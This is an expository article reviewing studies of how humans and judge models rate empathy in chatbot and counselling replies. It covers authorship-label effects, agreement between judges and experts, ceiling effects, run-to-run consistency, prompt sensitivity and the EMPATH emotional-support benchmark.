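Replies scored higher when raters believed a doctor had written them, by 0.35 points for the chatbot's replies and 0.25 for the doctors'. The real author made a bigger difference. The chatbot's replies scored about one point higher than the doctors' when raters held the same belief about who wrote both, as in a study that hides the author. If raters know who wrote each reply, the chatbot scores 3.30 and the doctors 2.58, so the chatbot's lead shrinks by more than a quarter, to 0.72.

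The exact size of the label effect is uncertain. Ruben and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check, misremembered the stated author or did not summarise the question accurately, which reduced the sample from 2,484 to 1,454. The groups that believed a chatbot was the author were then about half the size of the others. If the exclusions caused this, the people left in those groups may have been unusual, for example in how readily they accepted that a chatbot could write such a reply. Participants were also imagining someone else's worry, and a real patient might care more about who is answering.

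According to *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants and found that identical AI-written replies seemed more empathetic and supportive when people believed a human had written them. The studies were about emotional support, not medical advice, so the effect isn't limited to trust in doctors. Yin, Jia and Wakslak, who collected the Perceived Empathy data, reported in 2024 that an AI label also makes recipients feel less heard.

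An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to tell raters who wrote each reply. Hiding the author is better for comparing the wording of two replies. If the scores are meant to predict how patients will react to a service that openly uses a chatbot, raters need to know that a chatbot is writing. A judge model that reads unlabelled replies can only stand in for raters who don't know the author.

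People's expectations of an AI system can affect their ratings even when they all know they are using one. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six GPT or Claude models to create an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms. Each person first saw a web page that either described their model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker model from the same family.

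Before using the model, people who had seen the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had seen the unflattering one. The gap narrowed as they worked with the model but did not close. The quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, depended on the model people had actually used, not on the description. How much their opinion changed was related to whether the model had met their expectations, but not to the quality of their work.

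Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' ratings measure expectations at least as much as they measure the model. That is a strong claim given the results, because using the model did move ratings towards its real ability, and participants used it for only three tasks. They rated usefulness, ease of use and intelligence, not empathy. Expectations might matter more for empathy, because users have no finished product to check their impression against, but testing this would require a similar experiment with supportive conversations.

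## Affective and cognitive measures of empathy

Yao and colleagues concluded that language models' cognitive empathy was "consistently high and stable", while their affective empathy varied and depended heavily on the judge. This combines a claim about how models write, that they are better at expressing understanding than at sharing feelings, with a claim about measurement, that raters agree more about expressions of understanding than of feeling.

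Whether a chatbot is better at cognitive than affective empathy is a separate question from whether its scores for one vary more between raters. If every rater gave a chatbot 4.5 for understanding and 3 for warmth, it would be better at cognitive empathy, but both scores would be equally stable. If another chatbot averaged 3 for both and only its warmth scores varied between raters, its affective scores would be less stable, but it would be no better at cognitive empathy.

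High cognitive scores are weak evidence that models are especially good at cognitive empathy. In the mental health study by Badawi and colleagues, experts gave all nine language models higher average scores for understanding than for empathy, by 0.2 to 0.7 points out of 5. But the published averages imply an even larger gap, about 3.8 against 2.8, for the original human counselling replies used for comparison. Since the human replies show the same pattern, high scores may be easier to get on the understanding scale.

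### Cognitive scores near the maximum

The measurement claim rests largely on two average scores for cognitive empathy across the 312 speeches in Yao and colleagues' study. On a scale that ends at 3, GPT-4o's average was 2.85 and Claude 3.7's was 2.81. GPT-4o never gave a 1, so it must have given a 3 to about 85 percent of the speeches. Claude must have given a 3 to at least 81 percent. Two judges who assigned scores at random in these proportions would agree on more than 70 percent of the speeches.

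The close averages are therefore probably due, at least in part, to a ceiling effect. The two judges' scores correlated less for cognitive empathy than for affective empathy. If cognitive ratings depended less on the judge, the two judges should have agreed more about which speeches were more empathetic.

A ceiling effect could also explain why cognitive scores hardly changed with the patient's illness. They stayed between about 2.8 and 3.0 for every diagnosis, while affective scores differed by nearly a point between Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. Alternatively, the speeches may have shown equal understanding whatever the illness. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

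The four people who rated some of GPT-4o's speeches gave scores further below the maximum. Their averages ranged from 2.25 to 2.70 for cognitive empathy and from 2.10 to 2.75 for affective empathy. The somewhat narrower cognitive range slightly favours the measurement claim, but there were only four raters and they did not all read the same speeches.

The top cognitive score may have been easy to reach in this study. It required a speech to reflect the speaker's situation "with insight and precision", but the prompts gave only the patient's background, diagnosis and outlook, and no words from the patient. A model could meet much of this requirement by restating the prompt.

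In a supplementary test in the same study, Yao and colleagues applied EmotionQueen, an existing empathy benchmark, with a panel of five GPT-4o judges. The models averaged about 1.1 out of 3 for recognising unstated emotions, which is a part of cognitive empathy, and about 2.0 for recognising intentions. The 1.1 may be as uninformative as the 2.85, since a prompt in which nobody expresses a feeling gives a model little to recognise. But the two scores show that the same judge model can rate cognitive empathy near the top or the bottom of the scale, depending on the rubric.

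### Seven qualities of mental health replies

Badawi and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. Their first dataset, MentalBench-100k, contains 10,000 short exchanges from three counselling datasets. Each has a user's message, the original reply and new replies from nine language models, ranging from GPT-4o to small open models such as Qwen-3-4B. Some of the original replies are partly machine-written, because one of the counselling datasets had been reworded with ChatGPT.

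The second dataset, MentalAlign-70k, uses 1,000 of these conversations. Three experts with psychiatric training and four judge models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini) scored all ten replies to each message on seven qualities. Each judge gave 70,000 ratings, and another 70,000 came from the experts, who did not know the source of each reply. To limit self-preference, the researchers excluded each judge's scores for its own replies, so they compared every judge with the experts on nine sources of replies.

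The table gives the range across the four judges. Bias is the judge's average minus the experts' average.

| Quality | Group in the study | Consistency, ICC(C,1) | Absolute agreement, ICC(A,1) | Bias | Correlation on single replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Cognitive | 0.85–0.95 | 0.48–0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.53–0.61 |
| Informativeness | Cognitive | 0.86–0.92 | 0.68–0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 | 0.54–0.62 |
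| Relevance | Cognitive | 0.31–0.73 | 0.14–0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 | 0.33–0.44 |
| Safety | Cognitive | 0.26–0.69 | 0.12–0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.36–0.52 |
| Empathy | Affective | 0.84–0.91 | 0.29–0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.47–0.50 |
| Helpfulness | Affective | 0.73–0.90 | 0.39–0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 | 0.51–0.59 |
| Understanding | Affective | 0.36–0.87 | 0.18–0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 | 0.33–0.46 |

Badawi and colleagues conclude that judge models rank systems reliably on cognitive qualities such as guidance and informativeness. They consider affective ratings less trustworthy because the judges inflate them and the consistency estimates are less precise. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude's consistency, for example, was 0.76 to 0.98 on guidance but 0.43 to 0.96 on empathy.

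#### Ranking nine sources and rating one reply

Both ICCs compare averages over about 1,000 conversations, so they are weak evidence about single replies. The study does not report correlations at that level, but they follow from its published error statistics:

r = [s²(E) + s²(J) − (MSE − bias²)] / [2 × s(E) × s(J)]

Here s(E) and s(J) are the standard deviations of the experts' and the judge's scores, and MSE is the mean squared difference between them. For GPT-4o's empathy ratings, s(E) is 0.975, s(J) is 0.603, the MSE is 1.391 and the bias is 0.817, which gives a correlation of about 0.50, compared with a consistency of 0.835 on the averages. Even the 0.50 partly reflects differences between sources, because it pools strong and weak ones.

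The ICCs also depend heavily on one source, the original counselling replies. The published averages imply that the experts gave these replies only about 2.1 for guidance and 2.8 for empathy. The language models averaged 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance and 3.62 to 4.60 for empathy. Among the nine sources that Claude judged, removing the original replies would cut the variance of the experts' average scores by about 60 percent for guidance and 70 percent for empathy.

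This probably helps explain why the empathy estimates are so imprecise. To calculate the confidence intervals, the researchers repeatedly drew nine sources at random with replacement and recalculated the ICC. About 35 percent of these draws leave out the original replies. The remaining sources differ less on empathy than on guidance, so the ICC for empathy can fall further in those draws. The wide intervals for empathy may therefore reflect how similar the language models were rather than a special difficulty in judging feelings.

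#### How good is the expert standard?

The experts took five to ten minutes to review one conversation with its ten replies, which leaves four to nine seconds per rating, including reading time. At that speed, a general impression of a reply could easily influence all seven scores. The judge models could have had the same problem, because they gave all seven scores in a single answer.

The reported total of 80 to 170 hours is about enough time to read each conversation once. If only one expert read each conversation, each reference rating is one person's opinion. Badawi and colleagues do not report how closely the three experts agreed, so it's impossible to tell how much of the disagreement with the judges comes from the experts. The low correlations for understanding could mean that the judges rated it badly, that the experts rated it inconsistently, or both.

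### Sorting the seven qualities again

The study's "cognitive" group measures practical help rather than cognitive empathy. Guidance is the ability to offer next steps, and informativeness is how useful the suggestions are. A reply containing only good advice could score well on both, but it would score 0 for every kind of empathy on EPITOME. The finding that judges rank models well on guidance therefore applies to practical help.

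Of the qualities Badawi and colleagues score, understanding is the closest to cognitive empathy, although they put it in the affective group. They define it as how accurately a reply reflects the user's emotional experience and mental state. Their empathy score is mostly affective because it covers warmth, validation and concern. Helpfulness concerns reducing distress, which is an effect on the user and not a kind of empathy. A comparison of affective and cognitive empathy therefore has only one measure of each.

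| Judge | Consistency, empathy | Consistency, understanding | Absolute agreement, empathy | Absolute agreement, understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

No judge ranked the sources more consistently with the experts on understanding than on empathy. GPT-4o and o4-mini were about equally consistent on both, and Gemini was much less consistent on understanding. Gemini's average for understanding was 4.88 out of 5, so a ceiling effect may have contributed, but that doesn't fully explain the result because GPT-4o averaged 4.82 and still had a consistency of 0.82. On single replies, all four judges agreed with the experts less about understanding than about empathy.

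Absolute agreement was better for the cognitive measure, with three of the four judges closer to the experts on understanding than on empathy because they inflated it less. But they also had less room to inflate it, since the experts' average was about 4.5 for understanding, half a point below the maximum, and about 4.0 for empathy, a full point below.

Dividing each judge's bias by the gap between the experts' average and the top of the scale gives a rough correction for the scale's upper limit. For empathy, the four judges' biases were between 58 and 78 percent of this gap. For understanding, the biases of GPT-4o, Gemini and o4-mini were between 58 and 76 percent of the gap, and Claude's was 6 percent. Relative to the gap, the judges other than Claude were about as lenient on understanding as on empathy.

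The rater's effect on affective scores also depends on which raters are compared. Empathy scores changed more than scores for any other quality when a judge model replaced the experts, but less than most when one judge model replaced another. The judges' biases differed by at most 0.24 points for empathy, compared with 0.37 for understanding, 0.52 for guidance and 0.61 for informativeness. Yao and colleagues' two judges showed the opposite pattern, although a ceiling effect may again have reduced the differences between the judges' empathy scores here.

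Even the new sorting is imperfect, because the two scales overlap. For example, a middle score for empathy requires "some signs of emotional understanding". Validation, or telling people that their feelings make sense, is also hard to place. Badawi and colleagues include it in their mostly affective empathy score. Yao and colleagues use a validating sentence as their example of cognitive empathy, but also require validation for the top score in affective empathy.

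### Where experts disagree

Kumar and colleagues' comparison of raters avoids one problem with the mental health data by reporting how closely each pair of experts agreed on each question. The table gives weighted kappas for the questions closest to the two kinds of empathy. The first three are EPITOME's mechanisms, the next two come from Lend an Ear, and the last two from Perceived Empathy.

| Question | Kind of empathy | Between experts, median (range) | Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts' median | Crowdworkers with experts' median |
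|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Affective | 0.53 (0.35–0.56) | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Interpretations | Cognitive | 0.29 (0.26–0.62) | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Explorations | Cognitive | 0.76 (0.74–0.84) | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Validating emotions | Either | 0.39 (0.25–0.58) | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Demonstrating understanding | Cognitive | 0.43 (0.37–0.47) | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Feeling cared for | Affective | 0.55 (0.39–0.60) | 0.60 | 0.14 |
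| Feeling understood | Cognitive | 0.60 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 | 0.20 |

Agreement on emotional reactions, the affective mechanism, falls between agreement on the two cognitive mechanisms, interpretations and explorations, so the cognitive measures are not consistently more stable. In Perceived Empathy, the experts agreed about equally well on whether a reply would make someone feel cared for and whether it would make them feel understood.

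The low figure for interpretations seems to come mainly from one expert, who agreed with the other two at only 0.26 and 0.29, while those two agreed with each other at 0.62. This also helps explain how Gemini reached 0.59 on a question that seemed to divide the experts. When two of three raters share a standard, the median mostly follows it, so Gemini's score does not mean that it resolved the ambiguity.

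In EPITOME, the affective ratings also held up best when crowdworkers replaced experts. With only 50 conversations per framework, modest gaps between these kappas could be due to chance. The gap between 0.29 and 0.76 within the cognitive mechanisms is less likely to be.

### Observable behaviour and inferred states

Kumar and colleagues explain the pattern differently, proposing that raters agree when they can point to what they are scoring in the text. A rater can look for questions when scoring explorations, but scoring interpretations requires deciding whether a sentence shows that the supporter understood. Two people may infer different things from the same words.

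Their results for advice fit this explanation, because raters can see the next steps in a reply without inferring what the supporter felt or understood. The experts' median kappa was 0.77 for practical advice in Perceived Empathy and 0.69 for unsolicited advice in Lend an Ear. The explanation also fits the mental health study, where judges agreed with the experts most on guidance and informativeness.

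Other questions do not fit the pattern of raters agreeing more on what they can see. In Lend an Ear, the experts' kappa was only 0.43 on whether the supporter used paraphrasing to demonstrate understanding, which is visible in the text. Their kappa was higher, at 0.66, on how much effort the writer had put into a reply, which nobody can observe directly. The experts may have used length as a clue to effort. For paraphrasing, they may have had to decide for themselves how close a sentence must be to the original to count.

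The experts agreed least on fluency, with a median kappa of 0.28, even though readers can directly observe how easy a text is to read. If nearly all the replies were easy to understand, the low value could reflect kappa's tendency to fall when most scores are the same. Measured agreement depends on how much the replies differ as well as on how visible the quality is.

#### A test with 25 models

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tests the explanation on personality traits rather than empathy. The study collected 2,500 replies from 25 language models to 20 everyday prompts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the replies on five traits, and no judge rated a model from its own company. Separately, 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same traits.

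The table compares the judges' average for each model with the human average. The human ratings were noisy, so the last column estimates the correlation with perfectly reliable human ratings by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability of those ratings.

| Trait | A high score means the model | Human–judge correlation | Reliability of human averages | Corrected correlation |
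|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | Refuses unclear requests, acts cautiously | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Boldness | Gives original, confident opinions | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

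The observed correlations give mixed support to the observability explanation. Guardedness has the highest correlation, which fits the explanation because a refusal is easy to see. Deference has the lowest, perhaps because a rater has to notice what a model refrained from doing. But verbosity, which should be the easiest trait to count, ranks only fourth.

After the correction, verbosity ranks first. The judges and the public may therefore have largely agreed on which models were verbose, with noise in the human ratings hiding the agreement. This favours observability, but the correction is unreliable when the reliability of the human ratings is as low as 0.31. With only 25 models, the order of the traits is uncertain even before correction. The 95 percent confidence intervals are −0.21 to 0.59 for deference and 0.18 to 0.84 for guardedness.

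The model judges' verbosity scores also tracked reply length more closely than the human scores did, with correlations with word count of 0.87 and 0.44 respectively. Verbosity here meant unrequested additions, so a long answer to a question that needed one should not have counted as verbose. Judge models can agree with one another because they all rely on the same observable feature, even where it is only a rough sign of the quality they are rating.

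How observable a quality is explains the results better than whether it is affective or cognitive. For raters to agree, they also need a rule for what counts as evidence of the quality, and the replies have to differ in it. "I feel really sad for you" visibly states a feeling, which may be why raters agreed more on emotional reactions than on interpretations. The sentence doesn't show whether the writer was sad, so a rubric that asks raters to decide that encourages them to guess.

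Contreras also had each model fill in a questionnaire about its own behaviour, 30 times per question. The models' answers were very consistent, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09. For responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and 0.18 with the human ratings. This difference was barely statistically significant and came from one of several traits, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, language models judge responsiveness by similar standards, which people only partly share.

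### Warmth and attunement

Keeman and Keeman suspect that language models share a similar mistaken idea of empathy. Their rubric rewards attunement, meaning a reply that fits what the person feels and needs, rather than maximum warmth. A reply whose validation is merely performative can score at most 3 out of 5. Where the judges and the psychologist disagreed most, the judges gave a 4 or 5 to warm replies that the psychologist scored 1 or 2.

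They attribute this to training. Developers train chatbots on human approval, which rewards warm and agreeable replies, so the same models may score warm replies higher when they act as judges. This explanation is plausible, but the study could not test it because it did not vary the judges' training.

The extreme cases also exaggerate the overall difference, because the researchers picked them for their large gaps in scores, and any two raters with noisy scores will have some cases like these. Across all 173 messages, Claude's average empathy score was lower than the psychologist's, so not all three judges inflated their scores overall. The ICC with the psychologist's scores was 0.35 for Claude, 0.02 for GPT and 0.05 for Gemini.

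The three judges had identical instructions, but their alpha for empathy was 0.24, the lowest of all the qualities. A shared preference for warmth also can't explain this disagreement, because judges that simply rewarded warmth should have agreed well with one another and badly with the psychologist. It is more likely that the judges differed in which validation they considered real and which they considered performative.

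#### Error or a different construct?

In one scenario, a user was in immediate danger of self-harm. The chatbot stayed warm and suggested a calming exercise but did not direct the user to emergency help or involve a parent who was present. Each judge gave this reply at least a 4 for empathy, while the psychologist gave it a 0.

If empathy means attunement, the judges' scores look like clear errors, because missing the danger means misreading the person. If it means expressing warmth and concern, a 4 is easy to defend, and the psychologist's 0 seems to penalize the reply twice for poor crisis handling, which the rubric scored separately. The psychologist's alarm at the missing safety measures could also have lowered the empathy score through a halo effect.

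The disagreement is therefore partly about how to weigh affective empathy, which includes warmth, against cognitive empathy, which includes understanding what the person needs. Raters who give a single score must decide how much warmth can make up for a lack of understanding. Keeman and Keeman's rubric addresses this by limiting the score to 3 when the rater judges the validation to be performative, but raters who agree on the rule can still disagree about whether the validation is performative.

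Different definitions of empathy probably do not fully explain why judge models score it higher than experts do. Badawi and colleagues defined empathy as warmth, validation and concern, and their judge models still scored it 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the expert clinicians did. Rewarding warmth was correct under that rubric, so the gap looks more like leniency by the judge models, unless the clinicians applied a stricter definition than the one they were given.

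Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking for separate scores for warmth and for how well the reply fits the person's situation. They could then write pairs of equally warm replies in which only one responds to what the user said. A judge that gave both replies the same score for fit would be making an error. If it gave the responsive reply a higher score for fit, its high empathy scores would more likely reflect a different definition of empathy.

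The human scores need a similar check, because they all come from one psychologist. Keeman and Keeman are preparing a study with several human raters. If independent clinicians also give the warm but badly fitting replies a 1 or 2, the evidence that the judge models are wrong will be much stronger. If the clinicians disagree with each other, no judge model can agree with all of them.

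## Whether one rater repeats its own scores

Intra-rater consistency is the degree to which a rater gives the same material the same score on different occasions. Some papers use similar terms for something else. Yao and colleagues use "intra-model" and "intra-rater" bias to describe self-preference in how GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 scored their own speeches. A judge that gave its own replies an extra point every time would have a strong self-preference and perfect intra-rater consistency.

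A score can change for several reasons, and researchers can separate them only by changing one thing at a time.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a different score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Only the run | Reply, judge, instructions | Random variation in the judge |
| Instructions or rubric | Reply, judge | Sensitivity to wording or criteria |
| Version of the judge | Reply, instructions | A difference between versions |
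| The reply | Test scenario, judge, instructions | Variation in the evaluated model, perhaps mixed with variation in the judge |

A benchmark's results can change between runs even if its judge is consistent, because a chatbot may answer the same message well in one run and badly in the next, and those answers should get different scores.

### The same text scored again

Language models usually pick each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model should always pick the most probable word. At higher temperatures, a model used as a judge can give the same reply a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next.

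In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight models rate the same material three times with identical instructions. When the models judged whether a summary was faithful to its source, Krippendorff's alpha across each model's three runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-distilled Qwen model and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations, the values fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Qwen3, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3 percent of cases.

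Newer judges can be much more consistent. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how misaligned other models' answers were. At temperature 0, it gave 94 percent of the answers the same score on all three runs, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.977.

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) tested recent judges on material closer to empathy research. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 each scored 18 simulated Japanese-language counselling sessions three times. They rated empathy, partnership, overall quality and two skills from motivational interviewing, a method that helps clients find their own reasons to change. The ICC for a single run ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the judge and the quality. Some of the low values may reflect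 a ceiling effect, since Gemini's average for overall quality was 4.88 out of 5.

Judges are also less stable when they choose between replies of similar quality. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. The flip rate, the share of runs that did not produce a judge's most common verdict, averaged 13.6 percent. Each judge had a median flip rate of 6 percent or less but went above 20 percent on eight pairs. The highest rate was 56 percent. A rate above 50 percent was possible because the judges could also declare a tie.

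Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality. When the judges scored the answers separately, the two sets averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so there was often little reason to prefer either. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers between runs, so some flips may be due to the order rather than chance.

Even small random variation in a rater's scores can affect a ranking. In tests for *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini scored 200 items per task ten times. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones. But neighbouring models in the ranking often differed by about the same amount.

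Setting the temperature to 0 removes much of this variation, but Yagubyan still found some inconsistency. Yagubyan suggests that it comes from how providers run their models, for example from rounding errors that depend on which requests a server processes together.

### How consistent people are

It is hard to tell whether people would be more consistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks contain no data on how well human annotators agree with themselves, although researchers routinely report this in essay grading and clinical diagnosis. The empathy-rating studies described so far compare people with each other or with models, and none had anyone score the same reply twice.

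The closest evidence comes from *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), in which people rated scenarios on 17 dimensions of how someone might appraise an emotional situation. The researchers measured how each person's ratings departed from those of others who rated the same scenario, then compared each person's average departures in one half of the scenarios with those in the other half. The correlation was 0.659, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from consistent personal habits rather than carelessness.

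The same people agreed only weakly with one another. Averages over about 3.7 raters had a reliability of 0.441, which implies about 0.18 for a single rater by the Spearman-Brown formula. People can therefore be fairly predictable individually and still disagree with each other. Nobody in this study rated the same scenario twice, so it does not show how often a person would repeat a score.

A direct test would be to have the same people rate the same replies again after a few weeks. People who remembered their first scores would seem more consistent than they are, so the gap would have to be long enough for them to forget. A judge model that starts each run afresh needs no such gap.

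### The same judge with different instructions

A judge that repeats its scores exactly may still change them when someone edits the prompt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared an original prompt with three trivially edited variants: one with typing errors in five important words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. Seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used all four versions at temperature 0.

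Item response theory is the family of statistical models to which the Rasch model belongs. Choi and colleagues used a version in which the probability that a text gets a score of at least k is:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β(k))))

θ is the quality of the text, β(k) is the threshold for score k, and α is how sharply the prompt separates better texts from worse ones. If a text is one unit above the threshold, its chance of reaching the score is 73 percent when α is 1 and 88 percent when α is 2. Each of the four versions of the prompt has its own α and thresholds, but a text's θ is the same under all of them, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the prompt from the quality of the text.

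The researchers then calculated two figures for each judge and quality:

- The coefficient of variation, C_V, starts from how much the estimated quality varies among texts that received the same score. It measures how far this spread differs between the four prompts. Choi and colleagues accept values up to 0.10.
- Marginal reliability, ρ, is the share of variance in the quality estimates that reflects differences between texts and not uncertainty. They accept values of at least 0.70.

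C_V can be close to zero even when scores often differ. This would happen if all four prompts produced equally noisy scores, because the spread would be the same for each. Marginal reliability would then be low, so judging consistency requires both figures.

No judge met both standards for every quality. Larger models were usually less sensitive to edits when rating text. For the fluency of summaries, C_V was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-4o mini. More detailed instructions often helped. They lowered C_V from 0.28 to 0.10 for GPT-4o's ratings of how natural a conversation sounded, and asking the model to reason step by step lowered it further to 0.01. But step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o mini's C_V on all five conversational qualities, including from 0.21 to 0.47 for naturalness, although Choi and colleagues present it as a further improvement.

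#### Twelve prompts for one judge

Rewording whole prompts can have a large effect on benchmark results. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts that asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether a model's reply to a dangerous request was harmful. All 12 used the same definition of harm. Half asked the judge to check each claim in the reply separately, and the other half asked for one overall verdict. Some prompts in each half also assigned the judge an expert role.

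The judge read the same replies from six models each time. It called 13.3 percent of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful with one prompt and 37.5 percent with another. Most of the variation came from surface wording rather than from the deliberate differences in the prompts' structure and role. Even among three prompts with the same structure and role, the rate for DeepSeek could differ by 20 percentage points.

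The highest- and lowest-ranked models kept their places, but some in the middle swapped. GLM-5 had a higher harmful-response rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one prompt (7.9 percent against 5.8) and a lower rate with another (15.0 against 16.8). Across prompts, the rate varied by 39.6 points for copyright requests, where people can reasonably disagree about what counts as harm, and not at all for harassment, where the judge found no harmful replies. Zhang had no human labels, so the results show that the scores depend on the prompt but not which prompt is best.

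Zhang's experiment did not include empathy, but empathy may be more like copyright than harassment in this respect, because the rater has to interpret the criterion. A prompt that calls the judge "an empathic communication expert" might therefore produce quite different scores from one that calls it "a crowdsourcing annotator".

### EMPATH

Chacón Sartori (2026) tested the effects of the rubric, the judge and the conversation separately in *EMPATH*, a benchmark for chatbots that offer emotional support. GPT-5.4 mini plays a person seeking help and improvises a conversation with the chatbot from a short scenario and a character description. In one scenario, a woman insists that she is fine but mentions that she has not eaten for three days and has given away her cat. A judge then reads the whole conversation and scores it from 1 to 10 on 19 metrics, which cover crisis handling, therapeutic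 quality, emotional safety, the chatbot's conduct over the whole conversation, and cultural fit.

The June 2026 tests covered GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model had one conversation per metric, 57 conversations in total, all in Mexican Spanish. Chacón Sartori works for MindSurf, which developed an earlier evaluation tool that supplied some of the metrics. None of the three models is a MindSurf product.

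#### A stricter rubric and a second judge

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored all 57 conversations twice at temperature 0. The standard rubric describes the behaviour expected for each range of scores. The strict rubric replaces these descriptions with five yes-or-no criteria per metric, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one question about the person's safety, and the score is the share of criteria met, multiplied by ten. GPT-5.4 also scored the conversations with the standard rubric.

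| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | Claude Sonnet 4.6, strict | GPT-5.4, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.79 | 6.95 | 8.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.63 | 7.63 | 8.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.05 | 6.84 | 7.47 |
| Average | 8.49 | 7.14 | 8.03 |

With the judge and the conversations unchanged, the strict rubric lowered the average score from 8.49 to 7.14 and moved Claude Opus 4.7 into first place. GPT-5.5's original lead was only 0.16, or three points in total over 19 conversations. Claude's lead under the strict rubric was 0.68, or about 13 points, which equals six to seven of the 95 yes-or-no criteria. Chacón Sartori did not test whether either difference was statistically significant.

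Scores fell by at least one point on ten metrics and rose on five. The average score for whether empathy was genuine and not manipulative fell from 6.3 to 3.3, though each of these averages covers only three conversations.

Chacón Sartori argues that the strict rubric corrects inflated scores and separates good conversations from bad ones more clearly. But scores that are lower and more spread out are not necessarily more accurate, and no clinician rated these conversations. The criteria may also narrow what is being measured, since a chatbot could ask the required safety question coldly and still pass.

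GPT-5.4 was stricter than Claude but ranked the three models in the same order. The two judges' scores were within one point of each other in 93 percent of cases and correlated at 0.84. Claude's standard scores were mostly between 8 and 10, so the 93 percent is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

Chacón Sartori takes the unchanged order as evidence that no result depends on a judge scoring its own model family. But GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.63 points when GPT-5.4 was the judge and by 0.16 when Claude was. Self-preference would produce a difference in this direction, though with 19 conversations per model, the 0.47-point difference could easily be chance.

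#### New conversations

For another test, Chacón Sartori ran the whole set of scenarios five times. Claude Opus 4.7 had the steadiest scores overall, but its score for providing crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10. Every run produced a new conversation, which the judge scored at temperature 0, so the 2 and the 10 were for different texts.

Chacón Sartori treats the variation as a safety property of the chatbot being evaluated, since one user might get help that another does not. That concern is real, but the model playing the user also improvised, and it may have shown clearer signs of danger in some runs, making the chatbot's task easier. Researchers would have to send the chatbot exactly the same messages each time to isolate its variation. To isolate the judge's variation, they would have to have it score the same finished conversation repeatedly, which this test did not do.

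Repeating the scenarios showed which low scores persisted. GPT-5.5 scored 6 for crisis detection in the original test but averaged 9.4 over the five reruns. Its scores for genuine empathy stayed low, averaging 5.2.

#### Two clinicians

Two licensed psychologists compared conversations from two undisclosed chatbots, one of them the MindSurf system that the earlier evaluation tool was built for. They agreed on which conversation was better in 47 percent of the 17 comparisons they both made, about what guessing would produce. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with one psychologist in 76 percent of 21 comparisons and with the other in 60 percent of 15. Only the 76 percent agreement was statistically significant.

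Chacón Sartori notes that the judge agreed with each psychologist at least as well as the psychologists agreed with each other. That standard is very easy to meet when the psychologists agree no more than chance. The comparison also used a different judge and different conversations from the main tests, so it does not validate the scores in the table.

### Judge models as essay raters

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a much larger study of essays, shows how a judge's version affects its scores. Sunkavalli pre-registered the main hypotheses before data collection began. Twelve judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen each scored 977 essays three times. These were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays.

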